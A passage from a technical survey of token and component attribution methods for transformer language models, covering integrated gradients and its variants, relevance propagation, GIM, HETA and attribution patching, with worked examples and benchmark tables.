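Users can use the gap to check the approximation error with only one extra forward pass, at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, and they recommend adding steps if the error is larger. Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

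The number of steps used in practice varies a lot. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes 20 steps from a zero baseline as common in language processing. That looks too low for recent models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model converged more slowly, and the experiments used 1,000 steps for it. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* that the step count can change the scores drastically, and they advise setting it separately for each input.

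A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Errors in individual tokens can cancel in the sum, and completeness holds for any baseline, so the check can't detect a poor choice of baseline. Closing the gap may also bring little benefit. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) ran IG with 50 and 250 steps on BERT, a model that reads a whole sentence at once. The gap shrank from 0.304 to 0.055, but the result of a deletion test barely changed. Deleting the top-ranked 20% of words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.345 with 50 steps and 0.352 with 250.

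Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so for a short prompt, 50 steps take about as much compute as 100 forward passes, and 500 steps about as much as 1,000. The steps are independent, so many can run in one batch. Each additional target or baseline requires another full run. *XU-RS* (2026) compared prompts with 128 reference inputs, using 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting diagnostic runs.

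### What stands for a missing word

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline, since it is a valid input that plainly shows no object. Text has no equivalent, so they use the zero vector, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in IG scores on one task and suggested that the zero baseline might be the reason. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists other candidates, including the average embedding and the embeddings of the unknown-word token and the mask token, which hides words during the training of models like BERT. Many people use the padding token, a filler that makes all the sentences in a batch the same length.

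The product example shows how much depends on this choice. The target is 0 at all three of these baselines, so all three pass the near-zero test, and in each case the exact scores for the input (2, 3) add up to 6:

| Baseline | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 2) | 5 | 1 |

The ranking of the two variables reverses between the second row and the third. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ explains part of this, because a variable that starts close to its final value accumulates credit over only a short distance. A token identical to its baseline always gets zero. Sundararajan and colleagues left the start and end markers unchanged in their translation baseline, so those markers could get no credit. *LIG* (2026), which applies IG inside single transformer layers, has the same problem. One of its baselines for attention is the receiving token's own vector,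 which makes that token's contribution to itself zero, so the method has to estimate that contribution separately.

Enguehard prefers the mask token to padding as a baseline. A model learns nothing about the padding embedding, so it might lie close to some particular word, whereas the model learns in training to treat the mask as a stand-in for any word. The choice made a large difference to IG on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, deleting the 20% of words with the highest attributions lowered the predicted probability by 0.445 with the mask baseline and by 0.251 with padding.

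*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) tested whether the baseline's output was near zero. With 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 when all were masks and 1.12 when all were padding. With a single token, it was 1.36 for a mask and 1.40 for padding.

Other results favour the zero vector. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines. The four performed about equally in one test, but in another the mask did best, zero came close behind, and padding and the average did worst. The paper recommends zero as the most reliable overall. Padding looks like the weakest of the common options, but the evidence doesn't show whether zero or the mask is better, and it comes mostly from classifiers rather than text generators.

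### Points between words

Most points on a straight path from the baseline match no token, so the gradients there may tell us little about how the model handles real text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the problem as the average distance from the points on a path to the nearest token embedding. They then bent the path to run closer to real words. Their method, discretized integrated gradients (DIG), handles each token like this:

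1. Before any attribution, list the nearest neighbours of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Start at the token's embedding w. For each neighbour a, make an adjusted copy. Keep each entry of a that lies between the matching entries of w and the baseline w′. Replace every other entry with wⱼ − (wⱼ − w′ⱼ)/m, a short step from w towards the baseline.
3. Pick one neighbour as the anchor. One rule takes the neighbour closest to its own adjusted copy, and another takes the neighbour with the most entries already in range.
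4. Add the anchor's adjusted copy to the path, move to the anchor itself, and repeat until the path is complete.
5. At each point, multiply each entry of the gradient by that entry's change up to the next point, and add up the results.

Suppose "dog" has the embedding (2, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), m is 5, and one neighbour is (1.5, 1.3). The neighbour's first entry stays because it lies between 0 and 2. Its second entry lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 replaces it, and the path passes through (1.5, 0.8).

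On DistilBERT with SST2, this cut the average distance to a real word from 0.344 to about 0.228. Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three sets of reviews and report that DIG beat IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. But their control weakens the case for searching carefully for anchors. With anchors drawn at random from the vocabulary, DIG on DistilBERT still achieved about 90% of its improvement over IG on the IMDB reviews and about 65% on Rotten Tomatoes.

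DIG also complicates the error check, because raising m makes the path longer instead of denser and so increases the completeness gap. To reduce the gap, Sanyal and Ren insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Three rounds of this reduced it from 4.9% to 1.9% in one test.

A DIG path can stray from the straight line, since each anchor depends on the one before. Sinha Roy and Kundu's uniform version (UDIG) places evenly spaced points on the straight line, looks for vocabulary words near each point, picks one by either of DIG's rules, and adjusts that word's entries as before. The extra search makes it slower than DIG. UDIG's median completeness gap was 15% to 31%, compared with 30% to 110% for DIG in the same experiments, but still far above the usual 5%.

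UDIG beat IG and DIG in nearly all of Sinha Roy and Kundu's tests, but those tests don't isolate the effect of its path. UDIG starts from a mask baseline, while their IG figures for SST2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline. Plain IG with a mask baseline did better on the deletion test in Enguehard's experiments than UDIG did in Sinha Roy and Kundu's, for all six pairs of model and dataset that the two papers share. Comparing numbers across papers is risky, but the new baseline may account for much of the gain that Sinha Roy and Kundu credit to the new path.

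### One word at a time

Enguehard sees a different fault in the straight path. IG moves all the words at once, so the intermediate inputs are whole sentences of half-formed words, whose meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) changes one word at a time:

1. Copy the sentence and replace word i with the mask.
2. Run ordinary IG along the straight line from this copy to the original sentence. Only word i moves.
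3. Add up the entries for word i.
4. Repeat for every word, then divide all the scores by their overall norm.

For the deletion test on SST2, the table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top 20% of words, where a larger drop is better.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
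| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| DIG | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| SIG | **0.466** | **0.473** | **0.398** | **0.440** | **0.393** | **0.392** |

DIG beats IG on all three models when the baseline is the padding token, but the order reverses on all three with the mask token. Enguehard takes this as evidence against the idea that paths need to stay close to real words. The scores for gradient times input, which uses no baseline, hardly change, so the reversal probably doesn't come from a change in the test itself. SIG scores best in every case and depends little on the baseline.

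SIG also takes N times as much computation as IG for a sentence of N words. Running it on 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT took about five days on one GPU. SIG with 10 steps still beat IG with 250 steps, and the two take about the same amount of computation on sentences of 25 words.

Most of that work is avoidable. Completeness applies to each word's path separately, so the exact score of word i before normalization is

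f(x) − f(x with word i masked).

This is a token ablation score, which can be computed without gradients by masking the word and running the model forward again. A 25-word sentence takes 26 forward passes, whereas SIG with 10 steps takes 250 forward and 250 backward passes to approximate the same 25 numbers. SIG probably also does well on deletion tests because it estimates the effect of removing each word, and those tests remove words.

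SIG also has the same weakness as ablation. Let f = min(1, x + y), with x = y = 1 and a baseline of 0. Either variable alone is enough for the full output, so removing just one changes nothing, and SIG gives both a score of 0. This is saturation again. IG gives each 0.5. In the product example, by contrast, removing either variable lowers the output from 6 to 0, so SIG gives both a score of 6, and the total is twice the true difference.

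### Tests on models that generate text

GPT, Llama and most other current language models learn only to predict the next token, so they have no mask token, the baseline that worked best for BERT. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models have no trained representation of absence, since they never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. Diffusion language models do have one, the mask token, because they learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, and the paper uses it as its baseline. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the entire prompt, so that the scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. That total is exact, but how it divides among the tokens still depends on the path. For next-token models, researchers mostly use imperfect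 substitutes. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), for instance, describes the padding embedding as the typical baseline.

Liu and colleagues examined gradients along the path from a zero baseline in LLaMA-3.2, a decoder-only model. For a prompt that led the model to predict "liberal", plain saliency highlighted the word "Columbia", while IG gave disproportionate weight to the first tokens. At α ≈ 0.01, where the input is almost blank, nearly all of the gradient fell on the earliest positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens regardless of their content. Gradients were also large at this end of the path, so it dominated the average. Layer normalization may contribute to these large gradients, because it divides by the size of its input and its derivative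 grows as the input shrinks. At intermediate α, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

IG also compared poorly with the unsigned version of gradient times input in the ablation benchmark of Liu and colleagues. It did clearly worse in 6 of the 12 comparisons, came within 0.01 in 5, and did better in only one. The largest gap was on Gemma-3 1B with LAMBADA, where IG scored −0.69 and gradient times input scored −1.56 (lower is better). The test zeroes embeddings, so a zero baseline should, if anything, have helped IG.

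Nguyen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG for their steering method and found IG the most reliable, both in language models and in models that also take images. Liu and colleagues took only 20 steps, well short of the 500 or so that Llama models needed in the 2025 convergence test, so integration error may account for some of their poor results. In their appendix, they also scored each token by the norm of its IG vector, which discards the sign and so loses completeness, whereas Nguyen and colleagues kept the sign and explained a contrast between two answers. More steps would reduce the integration error but not the distortion near the zero vector, because that distortion is part of the exact integral.

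## Why transformers distort gradients, and backward passes changed to correct it

Attention and layer normalization distort gradients at the prompt as well as near a zero baseline. Both distortions follow from short formulas, and several attribution methods change the backward pass to counter them.

### Saturated attention

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head turns the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The attention score a_j is the dot product of the current position's query and position j's key. A softmax turns the scores into the attention weights s_j, and the head outputs Σ_j s_jV_j, where V_j is the value at position j. A token can therefore affect the output through its value or through its key, which affects the weights.

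The derivative of a softmax weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p nears 1. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If two positions have scores of 4.6 and 0, their weights are about 0.99 and 0.01. Lowering the larger score to 0 would cut its weight by 0.49, but multiplying the derivative by the change in score gives a cut of only 4.6 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.05.

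When a head attends almost entirely to "France", the gradient assigns credit to "France" for the content of its value vector, but almost none to the words that led the head to attend to that token.

### Self-repair

The gradient of a score can also vanish when no weight is close to 1. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, derive this from the softmax. Write u_j for the rate at which the target f rises with the weight s_j. Their formula rearranges to

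∂f/∂a_j = s_j (u_j − Σ_k s_k u_k).

The sum is the weighted average of u over all positions. A score therefore has a positive gradient only if the value at its position contributes more to the target than this average. When all the heavily weighted positions carry the same information, every score has a gradient near zero.

In their example, the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0), so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores makes the softmax shift its weight to the other, which leaves the output at 1. Removing both drops the output to 0. The two scores together account for the whole output, but the gradient and the single ablations attribute zero to each. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They also cite earlier work on self-repair elsewhere in the network, such as later components that suppress a signal less once it has weakened.

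They looked for self-repair in real models by picking cases where several positions contributed substantially to a head's output. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. They measured the change in the head's own contribution, Σ_k u_k s_k, with u held fixed so that later layers could not compensate. The result therefore shows that self-repair happens inside attention, but it doesn't measure how much self-repair changes the final logit.

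### Layer normalization

Llama models use a form of layer normalization called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Doubling the vector doubles the divisor too, so the output stays the same. If a target f depends on a vector x only through such a layer, then f(cx) = f(x) for every c > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

∇f(x)·x = 0.

The gradient of f is orthogonal to the input vector x, so the products of gradient and input sum to zero however strongly f depends on x. For example, let f = x₁/‖x‖ at x = (3, 4), where f = 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and the products with the input are 0.384 and −0.384, which cancel. If we treat the length ‖x‖ as a constant 5, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0) and the products are 0.6 and 0, which add up to f.

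The zero derivative is correct, since lengthening the vector has no effect, but it is a poor measure of contribution. In a Llama-style model, the blocks take normalized copies of the residual stream as input, so scaling an embedding leaves the first attention block's output unchanged. The scaling only changes the embedding's size relative to what the layers add to it. Signed gradient times input measures how the target responds to that relative size, which can differ a lot from the effect of having the word in the prompt.

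### Passing the output backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the target's value instead of measuring its slope. Its inventors designed it to score the pixels of images, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to rank attention heads. LRP starts with the target's value, which it calls relevance, and distributes it backward through the layers. Under its conservation rule, the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total:

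Σᵢ Rᵢ (one layer) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (the layer above) = f(x).

Every type of operation needs its own rule for dividing relevance among its inputs. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give these for a transformer:

- **Linear layers.** If z_j = Σᵢ w_jᵢxᵢ + b_j, each input gets relevance in proportion to its term in the sum: Rᵢ = Σⱼ R_j w_jᵢxᵢ/(z_j + ε), where the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. With inputs (3, 1), weights (2, −1) and no bias, z is 5, and a relevance of 10 splits into 12 and −2. A bias absorbs its own share.
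- **Activation functions.** Each has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through.
- **Products.** Each of the two factors gets half. In attention, half of the relevance goes to the weights and half to the values.
- **Softmax.** The score aᵢ gets aᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where the R's inside the brackets are the relevances of the weights.
- **Normalization.** The rule treats the divisor as a constant, and the relevance passes through unchanged.

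The normalization rule comes from Ali and colleagues (2022), who found that an ordinary linearization loses a fraction Var/(Var + ε) of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the vector's entries and ε is a small constant in the layer. With Var = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance remains. They also treated the attention weights as constants, which sends all the relevance to the values and none to the queries and keys. AttnLRP differs mainly in passing relevance through the attention weights.

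The softmax rule breaks strict conservation. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N, so part of its output acts like a bias. The rule is also gradient times input applied to the softmax, so it doesn't correct for saturation. If all the relevance is on one weight of 0.99, the rule passes back only a hundredth of it, multiplied by the score.

### Relevance as a changed gradient

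*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that one ordinary backward pass can compute all of this if we change a few local derivatives. If g is the gradient that reaches a number z inside the network, we define the relevance of z as R = z·g.

In a linear layer, the chain rule gives each input xᵢ a gradient of Σⱼ w_jᵢg_j. Multiplying this by xᵢ and substituting g_j = R_j/z_j gives the LRP rule (without ε), so linear layers need no change. The softmax needs no change either.

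For a product z = ab, the ordinary gradient with respect to a is b·g, which gives a the relevance abg = R. The factor b also gets R, so the total doubles, just as gradient times input gave 6 to each variable in 2 × 3. Halving both derivatives restores the total to R. In code, one writes the product as ½ab plus a second ½ab that the software treats as a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the forward result.

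LXT, the software for AttnLRP, changes the backward pass for activation functions and normalization. Its documentation page "How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?" uses the example of SiLU, which is x times the logistic function of x. The backward pass replaces the derivative with the ratio SiLU(x)/x. At x = −2, the derivative is −0.09 and the ratio is 0.12, so the replacement can change the sign. For normalization, the code treats the divisor as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

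Arras and colleagues report that AttnLRP in this form ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original software on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. The original software computed relevance explicitly at each layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same form for forecasting models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies relevance rules to each node of the computation graph that the differentiation software records.

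### How well relevance does

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method, AttnLRP, on LLaMA 2 7B by replacing tokens from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. On next-word prediction in Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, LRP with constant attention weights 7.85 and IG 4.05. Gradient times input scored 0.18, hardly better than random scores at −0.07, as one might expect from the effect of normalization. A method that combines attention maps with gradients scored 9.79, close to AttnLRP.

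But the ranking of methods depends on the model. Arras and colleagues built a test from about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The attribution target was the logit of the verb form the model chose minus the logit of the other form. The table shows how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
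|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gradient times input (signed) | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Gradient norm | **0.775** | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | **0.775** | 0.705 | 0.779 | **0.884** | **0.885** |
| ALTI-Logit | – | **0.867** | **0.885** | 0.690 | 0.614 |

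AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama. But it does worse than the simpler LRP on GPT-2, and a plain gradient norm matches it on BERT-base. Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families. Signed gradient times input does poorly everywhere and scores below chance on GPT2-small.

ALTI-Logit, which performed best on GPT-2, needs no backward pass. It splits the final vector into contributions from each block and traces the attention part back to the input tokens in a second, specially written forward pass. This pass needs the attention matrices and weights of the intermediate layers, so access to the model's output is not enough.

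### GIM: a softer softmax on the way back

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) adds a correction for self-repair to two changes that AttnLRP also makes:

1. It runs the forward pass as usual. In the backward pass, it recomputes each attention softmax at a temperature of 2, meaning that it halves the scores first, which spreads the weights more evenly.
2. It holds the divisor in layer normalization constant.
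3. It halves the gradient at three kinds of product: attention weight times value, query times key, and the gating step in the feed-forward block.

If three positions have scores (5, 5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0), the softmax puts about 0.498 on each of the first two positions and 0.003 on the third. The self-repair formula gives a gradient of 0.498 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0017 for the first score. At temperature 2, the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the same product is about 0.019, eleven times as large. The correction works by giving more weight to a position with different content. If every position carried the same information, the gradient would be zero at any temperature.

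Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets covering question answering, fact verification, sentiment and hate speech. The table shows comprehensiveness on FEVER, a fact-verification dataset. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output as more of the top-ranked tokens are replaced with spaces, so higher is better. AttnLRP has no results for Gemma.

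| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| IG | **0.47** | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AttnLRP | – | – | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.65 | **0.61** | **0.68** |
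| GIM | 0.42 | **0.39** | **0.62** | **0.75** | **0.69** | 0.51 | **0.68** |

GIM beats plain gradient times input by a wide margin on every model, but its lead over AttnLRP is at most 0.04 here, and it scores below AttnLRP on the smaller Qwen. On Twitter sentiment, it beats AttnLRP by 0.01 to 0.06 on four of the five models tested with both. Most of the gain seems to come from the changes that both methods make. When Edin and colleagues added GIM's changes one step at a time, the normalization and product changes improved results on all the models. The softer softmax improved them further on most models but sometimes hurt them on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models'.

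They also chose the temperature using results from Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets, one of them FEVER, which gives GIM a slight advantage there. They concede they can't show that correcting self-repair is what improves the scores, because a higher temperature changes the backward pass in other ways.

Edin and colleagues use an example from Judea Pearl to explain why a redundant component can deserve credit. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would still have died if one bullet were removed, but both soldiers are responsible. Similarly, a component that contributed to the actual output deserves credit, while a backup that starts working only after an ablation does not. This is a choice about what attribution should measure. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a word were deleted should prefer the ablation's result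 of zero.

### HETA: adding second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, leave the backward rules alone and add other measurements. The score of token i is

Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γIᵢ), with β = γ = 0.5 by default.

Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention-weighted flow of value vectors to the position of the prediction. Sᵢ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient at the token changes as its embedding moves. Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the predicted distributions before and after masking the token. None of the three can be negative, so the score can't show that a token lowers the target.

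The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has (T×d)² entries for T tokens of width d, or about 67 trillion for 1,000 tokens of width 8,192. HETA avoids building this table by computing its products with random vectors of +1s and −1s. It can compute each product by differentiating the gradient along that vector.

Pramanik and colleagues add curvature because gradients vanish in flat regions. In their example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), the gradient is zero at (0, 0), although raising x₁ to 2.1 gives an output of 0.1. But the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero. A saturated softmax has the same problem. The second derivative of a weight is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which at p = 0.99 is about −0.0097, as small as the first. Masking makes a large change, so it is more likely to detect such effects. In one ablation study of the full method, at least one of the top five tokens came from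 the relevant evidence in 86% of cases. This fell to 77% without the curvature term, 73% without masking and 70% without the attention term.

The reported gains are very large. On a test of long-distance dependencies with GPT-J 6B, HETA scored 10.3 on a perturbation measure, compared with 2.05 for the best alternative. But the main comparison omits AttnLRP and GIM, and some figures are inconsistent. One measure is the attribution on the evidence minus the attribution on an irrelevant passage, after scaling the total to 1. By that definition it can't exceed 1, yet HETA's scores range from 4.25 to 5.10.

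The reported running times are also doubtful. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds per 1,000 examples for GPT-J 6B on one A100 GPU, or less than half a second per example, and give the same time for 512 tokens and for 1,024. Masking each of 512 tokens in turn takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations on a model of this size, or 10 seconds at the GPU's peak 16-bit speed, without counting the curvature calculations. The full procedure is therefore probably much slower than reported. For prompts of 2,048 tokens, they recommend a version that approximates the Hessian and works in overlapping windows. By their figures, it halves the running time and cuts memory by a third with little loss of quality.

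### Is a changed gradient still an explanation?

LRP and GIM change the backward pass, so their result is no longer the derivative of the model, which is the obvious objection to them. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that LRP, unlike plain gradients, simplifies the model by treating parts of it as linear. They add that plain gradients explain the logit's derivatives, not the logit itself.

LRP holds the attention weights, normalization divisors and activation ratios constant, which makes the network linear in the embeddings (apart from biases). Relevance then divides up the output of this linear network exactly, but the linear network matches the real one only at the given prompt. The scores therefore describe how the model computed the logit for that prompt and don't predict what it would do with a different one.

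The scores can also depend on how a programmer wrote the model. For example, if f = ab with a = 2 and b = 8, then f = 16 and the product rule gives each factor a relevance of 8. If the same function is written as exp(ln a + ln b), the rules divide the relevance in the ratio ln 2 to ln 8, giving 4 to a and 12 to b. This violates implementation invariance, the axiom Sundararajan and colleagues cited in rejecting LRP.

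The usual reply is that attribution scores should be judged by their faithfulness, however they were derived. Scores are more faithful if removing the top-ranked tokens changes the output more. By that standard, the changed backward passes clearly beat gradient times input on recent decoder models. But this reply depends on the quality of the deletion tests, and good results on one model family don't carry over to another, since the best rules for Llama were not the best for GPT-2.

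Gradient estimates made from forward passes alone can't reproduce LRP or GIM scores, because those scores depend on holding quantities inside the model constant. The estimates come from differences between a served model's outputs, so they approximate its true gradient, including the effects of saturation, self-repair and normalization.

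## Gradients for internal components: attribution patching and attribution graphs

A backward pass from the output to the embeddings also computes how fast the target changes with every intermediate value in the model. Researchers can use these derivatives to score attention heads, neurons (the individual hidden units of a feed-forward block) and the connections between components. They mostly use them as a fast substitute for activation patching, an experiment that needs no gradients but requires a very large number of forward passes.

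### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains it with the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

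1. Run the clean prompt and save each component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. Everything after it runs as usual.
3. Measure how far the target moves towards its clean value.

The prompts differ in a single name. The rest of the task, such as working out that the next word should be a name, is the same in both runs and has little effect on the comparison. Nanda copied the whole residual stream at one position and layer at a time. In the early layers, copying restored the answer "Mary" only at the position of the changed name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position, so the model must move the information between those positions around these layers.

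Activation patching is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call it a standard technique but found little consensus on how to apply it.

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient for the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two heads each carry the full answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so only the first test detects them.

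Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each score. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, or 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Patching each of its 307,200 neurons at every position would take about 31 million. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla 70B and a 1,024-token prompt.

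### The first-order approximation

Let f(a) be the target in the corrupted run when a chosen component has activation a. Patching changes the activation from a_corr to a_clean, and the linear approximation to the result is

f(a_clean) − f(a_corr) ≈ (a_clean − a_corr)·∂f/∂a, with the gradient taken at a_corr.

Attribution patching resembles gradient times input, but it estimates the effect of replacing an activation on the corrupted prompt with its value from the clean prompt instead of with zero. A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt gives the gradients for every component. Each component's score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

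Nanda counts the backward pass as two forward passes, so the total is four forward passes, which reduces the compute for GPT-2 XL's heads about 30,000-fold. Skipping the weight gradients would reduce it slightly more. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the important heads.

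The scores are also additive within a layer. An attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum over positions. Additivity doesn't extend across layers, since part of an early head's effect passes through later heads.

### False negatives and AtP\*

Nanda compared the approximation with real patching on GPT-2 Small. The approximation was accurate for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but inaccurate for the residual stream and the first feed-forward block. Because of layer normalization, the size of a change matters relative to the rest of the stream, so replacing the whole stream is never a small change.

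Kramár and colleagues rank all components by attribution patching (AtP), then confirm the top ones with real patching. Confirmation takes one forward pass per component and exposes false positives, but an important component with a low AtP estimate may never get tested. They found two common causes of these false negatives.

One problem is that saturated attention hides the effect of patching a query or key. The correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient at those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

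The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the target by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect part by 11%, giving −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundred times too small. GradDrop corrects for this by running one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. The pass that blocks the indirect route gives this neuron an estimate of 10, which raises its average to about 0.9 in a 12-layer model. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves the work of the extra passes.

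AtP with both corrections is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain AtP beat every alternative they tried, including patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components, and the corrections made it miss fewer of these components. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For a dataset, they recommend AtP with only the softmax correction for attention components and plain AtP for neurons.

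These results concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. To check for important components that the ranking still misses, they patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

### Scoring connections

A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour, usually described as a set of components and the connections (edges) between them. The residual stream is a sum, so one can isolate what component u adds to the input of a later component v. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores that edge by multiplying the change in u's output between the two prompts by the gradient at v's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) shows that EAP also takes two forward passes and one backward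 pass, and reports that it outperformed the existing automated methods.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies the idea behind integrated gradients. Its method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over points between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the version for a single component c as

score = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂a_c, for k = 0, …, m − 1,

where the model computes the k-th gradient with input embeddings z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), and z and z′ are the embeddings of the prompts x and x′. The embeddings move in a straight line, but the activations inside the model generally don't, so these scores lose the completeness guarantee of ordinary integrated gradients. Another variant moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time, and multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers.

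### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on four models and four kinds of task: the John-and-Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method ranks the edges or components. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and patches everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

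F(C) = (m(C) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)).

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark summarises faithfulness across all circuit sizes with two scores. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better.

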